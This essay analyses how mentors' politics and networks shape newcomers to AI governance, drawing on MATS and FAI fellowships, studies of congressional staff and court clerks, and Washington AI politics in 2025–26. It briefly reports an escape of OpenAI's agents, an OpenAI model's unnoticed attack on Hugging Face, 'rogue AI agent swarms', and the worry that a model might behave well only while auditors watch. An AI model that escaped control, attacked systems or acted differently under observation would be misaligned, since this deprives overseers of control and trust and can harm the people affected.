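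### Introductions, references and employers

A good introduction includes advice about the person the newcomer will meet. *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court*, an analysis of forty years of votes, gives some idea of how much such advice can help. It found that a lawyer who had once clerked for a justice was 16% more likely to win that justice's vote than an otherwise identical lawyer who had never clerked. The advantage over lawyers who had clerked for a different justice was nearly as large, at 14% to 16%. Part of the advantage may arise because justices hire clerks who think as they do. But if Congress works similarly, a mentor who knows one senator's office well may be of little use with another's.

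About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares the applicants whom mentors put on their ranked lists with those they left off. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but 7.2% of those who did not. The difference was smaller for referees from government or a policy organisation, with mentors ranking 12.2% of applicants who had one and 8.3% of those who did not.

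These gaps overstate the effect of the reference itself. Many applicants whom MATS rejected early had never listed a referee, and people who know someone at an AI safety organisation have often worked in AI safety, which mentors would value anyway. The figures also cover every track, including the technical ones. Still, the analysis recommends showing reviewers the AI safety reference more prominently, as the easiest way to tell that an applicant is already in the field. That would help mentors find experienced people quickly, but it would also make it harder for a capable Republican aide whose referees are both members of Congress to be selected.

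The closest direct evidence from alumni is a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 responses. When alumni explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. But alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more likely to respond. The published results also contain nothing about politics, so they can't show whether fellows with conservative mentors ended up in different offices.

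How strong a résumé looks also depends on who reads it. A recruiter at an AI company will know what a MATS fellowship involves, but a rural congressman's chief of staff may never have heard of it and may be more impressed by a summer at the Heritage Foundation.

### An illustration: who should check AI models?

Suppose a newcomer asks four mentors whether outside auditors should check frontier models (the most capable AI systems) before companies release them. The mentors in this table are invented, and real people fit these types only loosely.

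| Mentor | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | First five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-trained researcher | A model escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon | Tests of dangerous capabilities; the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Compulsory audits, with a power to delay release | An evaluator at METR, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a GovAI researcher, a Horizon fellow in the Senate, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving |
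| Academic lawyer | Companies make safety promises that injured people cannot check or enforce | Court cases; the record of auditors in finance | Licensed auditors with legal duties to the public, and liability for false reports | A professor of securities law, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, a consumer advocate, an insurance lawyer, an aide to a state attorney general |
| Conservative think tank analyst | Costly rules protect the largest companies, and officials use audits to police speech | Compliance costs for start-ups; past disputes over online censorship | Competing private auditors, with some legal protection for companies that pass | A Republican committee aide, a start-up founder, a Heritage Foundation scholar, a free-market economist, a White House technology adviser |
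| Former defence official | China steals a model, or a hidden flaw disables a system that soldiers rely on | Security exercises; classified intelligence | Government testers with security clearances, who report in secret | A Pentagon testing official, an Armed Services Committee aide, a RAND analyst, a defence contractor's head of security, a former intelligence officer |

The newcomer could end up with four different memos. For example, the lawyer wants audit reports that a court can read, while the defence official wants to keep them secret. The researcher wants someone to have the power to stop a release, which is the power the conservative analyst most fears officials will abuse.

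The contacts then tend to reinforce the framing. The researcher's five contacts could all improve a section on testing for dangerous capabilities, but perhaps none would ask what the audits would cost a company with twenty employees. The analyst's five would ask that immediately, but might all overlook the possibility that a capable model would behave well only while auditors were watching. Showing the outline to one person from each row would reveal these gaps while they were still easy to fix.

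Actual mentors often don't fit these divisions. Hammond, a conservative mentor, suggests that his fellows work out how independent auditing organisations could operate in practice. Steve Bannon and other Trump allies asked that AI models be approved before release, which is close to the EA-trained researcher's remedy.

### The arithmetic of contacts

If the share of potential mentors who lean right matches the EA Survey's figure of 4.5%, and each meeting is an independent random draw, a newcomer who meets five mentors has about a 21% chance of meeting at least one who leans right. The chance rises to about 37% with ten mentors and about 50% with 15. For a right-leaning share *p* and *n* meetings, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

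Effective altruists are only a stand-in for mentors, so this table adds the two ends of the 2% to 15% range estimated earlier.

| Share of mentors who lean right | Chance of meeting one among 5 | Chance of meeting one among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 4.5% | 21% | 37% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% |

Mentors introduce newcomers to people they know, so newcomers don't meet mentors at random. Suppose one newcomer in ten enters through a circle where 36% of mentors lean right, and the other nine enter through circles where only 1% do. The average share is still 4.5%. But if each newcomer meets five mentors, those in the right-leaning circle have an 89% chance of meeting at least one who leans right, and everyone else has a 5% chance. Across all newcomers, the average chance is 13%, down from 21% if meetings were random.

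Clustering also makes extra meetings less useful. When newcomers outside the right-leaning circle go from five mentors to ten, their chance rises only from 5% to 10%. A fellowship that doubled its list of speakers by asking current speakers for suggestions could therefore change very little. One introduction to someone in a different circle would do more, if that person were willing to make further introductions.

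Research on job-hunting supports this up to a point. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that information spreads further through weak connections than through close ones, according to HR Dive. MIT News explains that close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news, while casual acquaintances have fewer contacts in common. LinkedIn tested the idea using data from when it had randomly varied which new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million users. Weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ones did, particularly in digital industries. Moderately weak ties helped most, so an acquaintance with a few mutual contacts was more useful than one with none.

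The LinkedIn experiments tracked job moves and have no data on political trust. A newcomer may learn that a Republican office is hiring from a brief acquaintance, such as a visiting speaker, but the office may want to hear from someone who knows the applicant well before it makes an offer. That reference probably has to come from someone who has supervised the newcomer's work.

### Studies of congressional staff and law clerks

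In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) studied whether congressional aides carry ideas from one office to another. They used employment records to find pairs of members who had employed the same senior or policy aide within about three Congresses, then checked whether each pair voted more alike than their party, district and personal characteristics would predict.

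A representative's ideology score was only slightly linked to the scores of the members connected to them in this way. If those members' average score rose by one point, the model predicted a rise of 0.028 points in the representative's own score. The link disappeared when Montgomery and Nyhan counted only senior staff such as chiefs of staff, which may mean that policy aides matter more for votes. Senior staff mattered more for effectiveness, the ability to get bills through Congress, where the corresponding figure was 0.043.

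Members who share an aide might vote alike only because aides move between like-minded members. To test this, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with junior staff who had no policy role and so should have had no influence. The voting link fell from 0.028 to 0.006, which is consistent with influence, but the margin of error was wide enough to include 0.028. They concluded that the similarities probably reflect both influence and shared views. The evidence for influence is weaker in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, where legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike.

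The size of the effect doesn't transfer easily to mentoring, because aides advise elected politicians who have public positions and voters to satisfy, while mentors advise people who are still forming their views. The staffing pattern in the House is more directly relevant. Of 12,938 senior and policy aides, fewer than 50 had worked for members of both parties. A mentor who learned the job in Democratic House offices would have had very few colleagues who had also worked for Republicans, so the circles in Congress may be even more separate than those in the arithmetic above.

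Supreme Court clerks are another close comparison, although the influence runs from junior to senior. William Rehnquist, who later became chief justice, thought it unreasonable to suppose an eminent judge would abandon his views because "a stripling clerk" told him to. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Legal Rasputins?* by estimating clerks' politics from their donations. More than 70% of the clerks had donated.

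Conservative justices may hire conservative clerks, so Bonica and colleagues used the timing of hiring to separate clerks' influence from justices' selection. Justices usually choose clerks a year or two before the clerks start, so the choice reflects the justice's views at that time. If a justice's votes shift towards the new clerks' politics when the clerks arrive, influence is a better explanation than selection, unless the justice foresaw the shift when hiring.

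A Supreme Court justice cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with their most conservative clerks than in a term with their most liberal ones. The difference was 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in high-profile cases and 22% in legally significant cases. Bonica and colleagues think this pattern suggests that clerks persuade justices, because if justices were simply delegating work, clerks would have the most influence in minor cases. Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party affiliations of 532 former clerks and estimated a much larger effect, roughly a third of that of the justice's own ideology. But Bonica and colleagues point out that with this method, a justice's gradual change of mind can look like the clerks' influence.

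If recent law graduates can influence justices who know far more law than they do, an experienced supervisor can likely influence a newcomer. The clerk results also suggest that this influence is most likely to appear on important questions where the newcomer is undecided. Some justices seem to have chosen clerks with such influence in mind. Anthony Kennedy at times had conservative lawyers and judges screen his clerks, while Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired a liberal clerk, perhaps because he valued the disagreement.

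### Telling influence from selection

If most fellows with EA-trained supervisors went on to write about catastrophic risk, they might have learned to worry about it from their supervisors, or they might have applied to those supervisors because they were already worried. Applicants and mentors at MATS choose each other, so selection could explain much of such a pattern. Some Horizon fellows have written dissenting essays, which shows that mentors' influence is limited.

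Choosing a mentor doesn't mean agreeing with them about everything, though. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) observe in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* that people often match on the few characteristics that matter most for the relationship. A newcomer might choose a supervisor for their knowledge of computer chips and be exposed to their politics as well. Influence is most likely on subjects that neither considered when they agreed to work together.

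Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the two. Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence in career choice*, randomly assigned student teams in a Stanford entrepreneurship class either to mentors who had founded companies or to mentors who had not. The two groups of mentors were otherwise similar in age, education and work experience, according to Innovation Growth Lab. About two years after graduation, 37% of the students with entrepreneur mentors had started or joined a new company, compared with 28% of the others, as Stanford Engineering's *How the right mentor can foster young entrepreneurs* reports.

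The mentor's background mattered most to students who had little exposure to entrepreneurship. Among students with no initial plan to start a company and no entrepreneurial parent, having an entrepreneur as a mentor raised the share who went into entrepreneurship from 6% to 16%. Among those with no such plan but an entrepreneurial parent, the share was about 26% with either kind of mentor. The effect came from students who joined young companies, and Innovation Growth Lab notes that mentors made no difference to whether students founded their own.

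Political outlook may be harder to change than a choice of first job, so the Stanford numbers are not a forecast for AI governance. They do suggest that mentors would most affect newcomers who lack framings and contacts of their own. A former Republican staffer probably already has both, so a supervisor's politics would change little. A physics graduate who has never met anyone in government would depend much more on their first mentor.

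AI governance programmes could run a similar experiment. Each fellow would name several acceptable supervisors from different backgrounds, the supervisors would say which fellows they would accept, and the programme would choose at random among the pairings both sides had accepted. Every fellow would write a two-page memo on whether outside auditors should check frontier models, and name five people they would consult, before the fellowship, at its end and a year later. Graders who did not know who had supervised each fellow would record the harm, evidence and remedy in each memo. The researchers would also track fellows' references and jobs.

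The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 28% and 37%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the study would need about 420 fellows in each group, far more than GovAI's Washington cohorts provide. Detecting a large shift in the memos, equal to half a standard deviation on the graders' scale, would take about 64 fellows per group, which several programmes could manage together over a few years. They would still need enough conservative supervisors, who are in short supply.

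A cheaper version would let fellows keep the supervisor they chose and randomly give half of them a second reader from a different political background. One reader could comment on dozens of drafts. To study selection, the programmes could also borrow from *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, a field experiment on mentoring for new employees. In some cohorts the employer privately asked recruits whether they wanted to take part, and in others it assigned mentors at random without asking. A fellowship could likewise ask fellows in some cohorts whether they wanted a second reader, then assign readers at random regardless of their answers. If the memos changed mainly among fellows who had said no, an optional scheme would miss the people it could help most.

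## Who is believed in Washington since the 2025 change of administration

People who trained in AI governance before 2025 mostly learned to advise a government that already accepted much of their case. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and his administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test models. A fellow could propose improvements to those tests without first arguing that anyone should run them. From January 2025, fellows also had to make that argument, often to officials who associated it with their opponents.

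### From the repeal of Biden's order to the midterms

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never voted on the order, so no Republican was on record supporting it or had much reason to defend it.

The official language changed next. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, which Dean Ball had criticised for its long list of concerns. Ball had joined the White House as an adviser and was the plan's lead author, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

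Some of the earlier work continued under new names. The Action Plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. Newcomers who knew how to test models could still be useful, though they now had to explain a CV that emphasized "AI safety".

A fight over state AI laws then split the right. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The prospect of a decade without rules had made even people on the right nervous, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) counts two failed attempts by Republican leaders to put such a ban into must-pass bills. In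 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing David Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress.

Jon Askonas had predicted roughly this division of power in his December 2024 interview with Lee. He expected the tech right to have a lot of influence inside the White House and less in the agencies and Congress, where it still had to find allies.

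The split lasted into 2026 and reached the states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". In Utah, the administration told state Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Ball, who had left the White House by then, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that having no rules was best. In October Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) described the "populist push" against AI by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and otherwise a firm Trump ally. Republicans were therefore never a single audience that a newcomer could learn to address.

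Effective altruism became a term of abuse in stages. Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal* reports that on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the government would designate Anthropic's models a "supply chain risk" because the company had refused the military unobstructed access to them. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a post reproduced in *Department of War*, a thread on the effective altruism movement's forum, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

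The wider campaign began in September. Early that month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity. On 14 September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports all three remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Forlini's account of the campaign also quotes Hegseth, but those remarks date from the February dispute.

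A week later, a memo against effective altruism circulated inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a Trump political adviser who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who had built the movement.

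Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. They will choose which bills get hearings and hire most of the committee staff. But Trump remains president, so his appointees still run the agencies, and any AI bill will need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Advice that only one party believes is therefore unlikely to lead to a federal law before 2029.

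### Why an adviser's politics can matter

An aide who discounts advice because of who gives it may be acting rationally. Suppose a Republican senator's aide thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule on AI testing is necessary. One adviser, who has spent a career in AI safety and usually favours regulation, backs 90% of necessary rules and 60% of unnecessary ones. Another, who is sceptical of regulation, backs 50% of necessary rules and 5% of unnecessary ones.

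If 300 of 1,000 such proposals are necessary, the safety adviser backs 270 of those and 420 of the other 700. Since 270 is 39% of the 690 proposals backed, this adviser's support raises the aide's estimate that a proposal is necessary only from 30% to 39%. The sceptic backs 150 necessary proposals and 35 unnecessary ones. Since 150 is 81% of 185, the sceptic's support raises the estimate to 81%, even though the sceptic fails to back half of the necessary proposals.

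In general, if the aide starts with a probability *p* that a rule is necessary, and an adviser backs necessary rules with probability *a* and unnecessary ones with probability *b*, the aide's new estimate after hearing the adviser back the rule is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, this estimate depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 1.5 for the safety adviser and 10 for the sceptic.

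The theory behind this comes from *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), in which the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker may prefer an adviser who shares their leaning, because only that adviser is likely to give them a reason to change their mind. Suppose the aide in the example will recommend the rule only if they think it is more than 50% likely to be necessary. The safety adviser's support would leave that estimate at 39% and their opposition would lower it to 10%, so the aide would reject the rule either way. A busy aide therefore has no reason to meet the safety adviser, but does have a reason to meet the sceptic, whose answer could change the decision.

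The result reverses for a listener who leans the other way. If a Democratic aide starts at 70%, the sceptic's opposition lowers the estimate only to 55%, and the aide still supports the rule, while the safety adviser's opposition lowers it to 37%. People from AI safety organisations could therefore have the most influence with the new Democratic committee chairs when they advise against a regulation.

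An adviser does not have to be a conservative to persuade a Republican. The table adds a third adviser, an expert with a public record of rejecting weak proposals. All the figures are invented and apply to the aide who starts at 30%.

| Adviser | Backs necessary rules | Backs unnecessary rules | Aide's estimate if adviser backs the rule | Aide's estimate if adviser opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
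| Safety adviser who usually favours regulation | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Sceptic of regulation | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Expert who often rejects weak proposals | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |

The expert is almost as persuasive as the sceptic when supporting the rule, and much more informative when opposing it. This is the best argument for nonpartisan expertise, but it depends on the aide knowing the expert's record. A 24-year-old fellow has no record, so the aide has to guess from the CV and may use party or a previous employer as a rough substitute.

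A field whose newcomers share mentors can send many people to Capitol Hill without adding much evidence. If three safety advisers reached their opinions independently, their combined support would raise the aide's estimate to 59%. If they all learned the argument from the same supervisor, the aide should count them as little more than one adviser and keep the estimate close to 39%.

The sceptic's advantage also mostly disappears if listeners suspect that somebody picked the sceptic because they would be supportive. If the aide thinks the sceptic would back 30% of unnecessary rules, rather than 5%, the sceptic's support raises the aide's estimate to only 42%, hardly more than the safety adviser's support would. A conservative mentor or spokesperson is persuasive only while they are free to oppose rules, and is most persuasive after publicly opposing a few.

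The model covers only disagreements about facts. An aide may agree that a rule would prevent accidents and still oppose it because it gives a federal agency too much power. A Republican adviser might understand that objection sooner, but the aide would still hold it however much they trusted the adviser.

### Experiments on party cues

Researchers have recently used chatbots to test how much a messenger's politics matters, because they can change a chatbot's apparent politics without finding a different messenger. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people discussed a misconception with a chatbot. Those who had reason to think the chatbot was politically biased changed their minds less. If people treat human advisers the same way, the attacks on effective altruism could make its members less persuasive even to listeners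 who never check whether the accusations are true.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer to Calvert's theory. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement, guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it, and answered the same questions again after talking to an AI system. Challenging their expectations about the parties reduced polarisation. But participants counted as persuaded when they moved towards the middle of a 100-point scale, which is different from coming to agree with an adviser. Neither experiment tested congressional aides, who know more about politics than most people and have an employer to satisfy.

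*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), one of two studies on AI policy itself, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and invited them to sign online petitions. It found that politicising AI reduced the potential to mobilise people. Attaching the issue to a party may therefore make it harder to win over the public, although briefing a senator's aide in private is a very different situation.

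For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn AI into a partisan issue: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which groups take part, and which policy area the issue ends up in. Mentors influence at least the first three. A newcomer who learns from mentors to define the problem as discrimination, regulate it through a civil rights agency and consult only progressive groups could make a bill look partisan before any legislator reads it.

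Opinion polls are consistent with people following their parties on only some questions. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. In a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters.

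Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the two parties' supporters differ mainly in their views on regulation. Polls like this can't separate the influence of party leaders from other causes. Liberals may have become more worried partly because they distrust the people now in charge of the technology.

### When events and interests counted for more

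Three Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, joined seven Democrats in signing a House letter that asked for swift legislation on AI, according to FedScoop. They did so even though the letter was dated 15 September 2026, during the campaign and the day after Trump's "hoax" post. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in the Senate, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

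Both letters relied on recent incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about what such agents could do, and the House members pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed its model's attack on Hugging Face for about a week. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack, so a Republican could believe the story without trusting effective altruists or anyone they had trained. Advisers may still have mattered, because someone needs to have a bill ready when an incident happens, but published letters don't show whose advice a member took.

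There was agreement that Congress should act, but not on what it should do. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and sent members home until after the election. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on a remedy, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives Trump's opposition as a reason consensus was elusive. The incident did much more to establish that there was a problem than to settle the details that advisers usually work on.

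On export controls, the chip industry's interests mattered more than who made the case. Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, was the kind of messenger that advocates of conservative outreach recommend, but his bill still failed. A trusted Republican could get the idea a fair hearing, but the chip industry still stood to lose just as much.

The September warnings from AI companies also allow a rough comparison of messengers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development, as Curi and Caputo report, and Trump rejected the idea whoever suggested it. But his allies concentrated their attacks on Amodei, because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against Trump meeting him because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Someone Trump found more congenial might have got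 the meeting. But Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by September, so the attacks were not a reaction to Amodei's personality or beliefs alone.

Public worry about AI also stayed high through the campaign. Forlini suggests that it grew, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, covered what appears to be the same poll on 16 September, two days after the campaign began, so the poll can't show the campaign's effect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

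Many Republican voters seem to want more AI regulation than Trump does. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. Since about a quarter of adults call themselves Republicans, most Republicans can't have been among the opponents. In a June poll described in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. This puts some pressure on Republican members of Congress, whatever their advisers believe.

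Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage. Disapproval of Trump has therefore not made Democratic advisers the public's preferred source.

### What a newcomer can do

A hypothetical newcomer finished a research fellowship in 2024, with a supervisor from the effective altruism movement and a stipend from Good Ventures. The newcomer is good at testing AI models, has no strong party loyalty and wants to work on federal policy.

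A newcomer first has to decide whether to mention the fellowship. Disclosing it will probably mean fewer interviews, and not only with Republicans. Gyauch-Lewis attacked effective altruism from the left in October, and a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy". Hiding the fellowship is riskier, since journalists in both camps already trace these connections. If the connection came out, an aide who had taken the newcomer for a neutral expert would have to reread every memo and decide which to discount. The damage could be worse after a change of power, when the new majority has a motive to investigate people who advised the old one.

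Simply rejecting the label doesn't work very well either. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and her brother has said he is not a member. The adviser who wrote the White House memo still placed both of them at the centre of the movement. A newcomer would do better to say who paid them, who supervised them and which of the movement's conclusions, if any, they reject, which gives the listener something to check.

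How much a job helps a newcomer's credibility depends partly on the next election. In 2025 a job at a right-of-centre think tank would have reassured many Republican offices about the newcomer's background. From January 2027 the committee chairs will be Democrats, and the same job may count against the newcomer there while still helping in the agencies. The reverse applies to a job at a liberal think tank. A career post in an agency is less affected by elections, but career officials have to carry out the current administration's priorities, and their organisation may be given a new name and purpose, as the AI Safety Institute was.

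Working directly for one party gives a newcomer the most trust, because colleagues see how they behave under pressure. It also leaves them the least flexibility. So few House aides have worked for members of both parties that the first job will probably determine which party the next one is with. An AI specialist on a Republican committee staff may well be looking for work this winter. They could take a job in the administration, but a new president will replace the political appointees in 2029.

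One person can't easily avoid that disadvantage, but a fellowship programme can spread it across its fellows. If a programme has placed ten fellows with Republicans and ten with Democrats, some of them will be close to whoever wins. Contacts in both parties also help with joint projects. Ted Lieu is promoting the Kill Switch Act with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, and privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. For such projects, each member needs an aide who is trusted by their own party and can work with aides from the other.

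Changing the framing looks easier, because the newcomer can do it without changing jobs. A memo on model testing might begin with Chinese theft for a national-security hawk, and with rogue agents or lost jobs for a populist. But each framing implies a different remedy. A senator who accepts the tests because America must beat China may drop them as soon as a company says they cause delay. Democrats will also be able to read the memo when they take over the committee, and its author may have to explain to the new chair why it never mentioned workers.

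Competition with China may matter less to voters than to officials. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many want it to make protecting workers a priority. Slightly less than half consider competition with China that important. Human control and jobs are therefore safer subjects for a newcomer who expects to advise both parties, though they may get less attention from the current White House.

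### Translating an argument and disguising it

An adviser translates an argument by starting with the reasons they believe, choosing the ones the listener cares about most, and putting them in familiar words. The recommendation and the degree of confidence stay the same. If the adviser gives reasons they don't believe or hides what they want the policy to do, they are disguising the argument.

Suppose the newcomer wants independent testing of models before release, mainly because an AI system might escape human control. They also believe the tests would find weaknesses that Chinese spies could exploit. Opening a memo to a China hawk with the spies is translation. It would be disguise to write that the tests will help American companies move faster while privately hoping they will slow the whole industry down. If the memos leaked to the newcomer's old supervisor, the supervisor would recognise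 the proposal and the facts in the first, while the second would embarrass the newcomer in front of both readers.

Leaving things out is harder to judge, because a two-page memo can't contain every reason. It seems fair to omit a reason that wouldn't change the listener's decision, but less fair to omit one that would, such as a belief that testing should eventually lead to a power to block releases. A hawk might support the tests but strongly oppose that power, and ought to know that the adviser wants it.

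The same distinction applies to disclosure. A newcomer who says "I trained at a fellowship funded by Good Ventures, and my main worry is loss of control, but here is why the proposal also matters for security" might lose a few listeners in the first minute, but would be free to give the same explanation to a Democratic chair in January.

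## What recruiting conservative and national-security mentors has achieved

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank in Washington, has run a programme since June 2025 for conservatives who want to learn about AI policy from other conservatives. FAI welcomed the first fellows on 13 June, according to its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception*, and held their closing party six weeks later. It has since lengthened the course to eight weeks and run it twice more, with 20 fellows each time. The third cohort ran from 29 May to 24 July 2026, and a fourth is due to start in winter 2027.

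### Inside FAI's fellowship

Fellows keep their jobs and spend two to three hours a week on the course, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In a typical week they attend a 90-minute session over lunch or dinner, read for up to an hour and work on a short memo. They also go on a weekend retreat. FAI pays for the meals and the retreat, offers a $1,500 stipend and does not require a technical background.

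The sessions begin with the basics of AI, then cover national defence, energy and reindustrialisation, chips and competition with China, the labour market, and the effects of AI on children and the family. Only the session on the family has "safety" in its title, and no session is devoted to loss of human control over AI. Fellows may still hear about the AI safety field's main worries, since the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) reports that speakers told the second cohort about the governance of computing power and threats to national security.

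Each fellow in the Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* writes a two-page policy memo, or does an equivalent project, on a topic of their choice. FAI assigns a mentor to guide the drafting, and the fellow presents the work in the second half of the course. FAI also promises one-on-one career advice from experienced technology policy professionals. So someone who knows Republican Washington reads the newcomer's draft and can later vouch for them. The mentoring is lighter than at MATS, where mentors typically meet their fellows for an hour or two every week to discuss a full-time project, because FAI fellows write their two pages around a day job.

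The speakers are well connected. They include Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, and Alexei Bulazel, senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Others are Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and FAI's own Samuel Hammond. Palantir profits when the armed forces buy more AI, and Coefficient Giving has long supported the Institute for Progress. Even this fellowship for conservatives therefore draws partly on Coefficient Giving's network, to which its fellows might want an alternative.

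FAI has renamed its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship for 2027. The programme is still for conservatives, and the new name should appeal to the White House because it uses the administration's own term for AI. But alumni who apply to work for a Democratic committee chair may have to explain the name.

FAI lists 38 alumni of the first two cohorts with their employers. Fifteen work in Congress, six in the executive branch or at independent federal agencies, and 11 at think tanks or advocacy groups. The listed employers include the offices of nine members of Congress, all Republicans, from the populist Josh Hawley to Todd Young, who helped lead the Senate's early work on AI law. Three more alumni work for the Senate Commerce Committee. ERA's published mentor lists had no obvious person who could introduce a newcomer to offices like these. Twice a year,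 FAI's course now brings together people who could make those introductions.

Most of the fellows probably had their jobs already, because FAI recruits working professionals. The list is therefore good evidence of whom the fellowship reaches but poor evidence that it gets anyone hired. Emerson Alden may be an exception. FAI lists Alden as a research intern in its winter 2026 cohort, and a few months later Alden was a research fellow there and had co-written a report on industrial robots.

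### A conservative mentor at MATS

FAI's fellowship teaches conservatives about AI, while Samuel Hammond's stream at MATS has a conservative supervise people who enter through a programme that grew out of AI safety. MATS says it is training "the next generation of AI safety researchers", and in autumn 2026 it paid them $5,000 a month for about ten weeks in Berkeley or London.

One of the seven projects Hammond suggests is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement", according to MATS. A fellow who chose it would presumably look for conservatives with an aptitude for AI policy, train them and get them into jobs quickly. Speed is useful because political offices often hire in bursts after elections and can't wait a year for a candidate to finish training. Fellows can propose something else, though, so the project may not have placed anyone yet.

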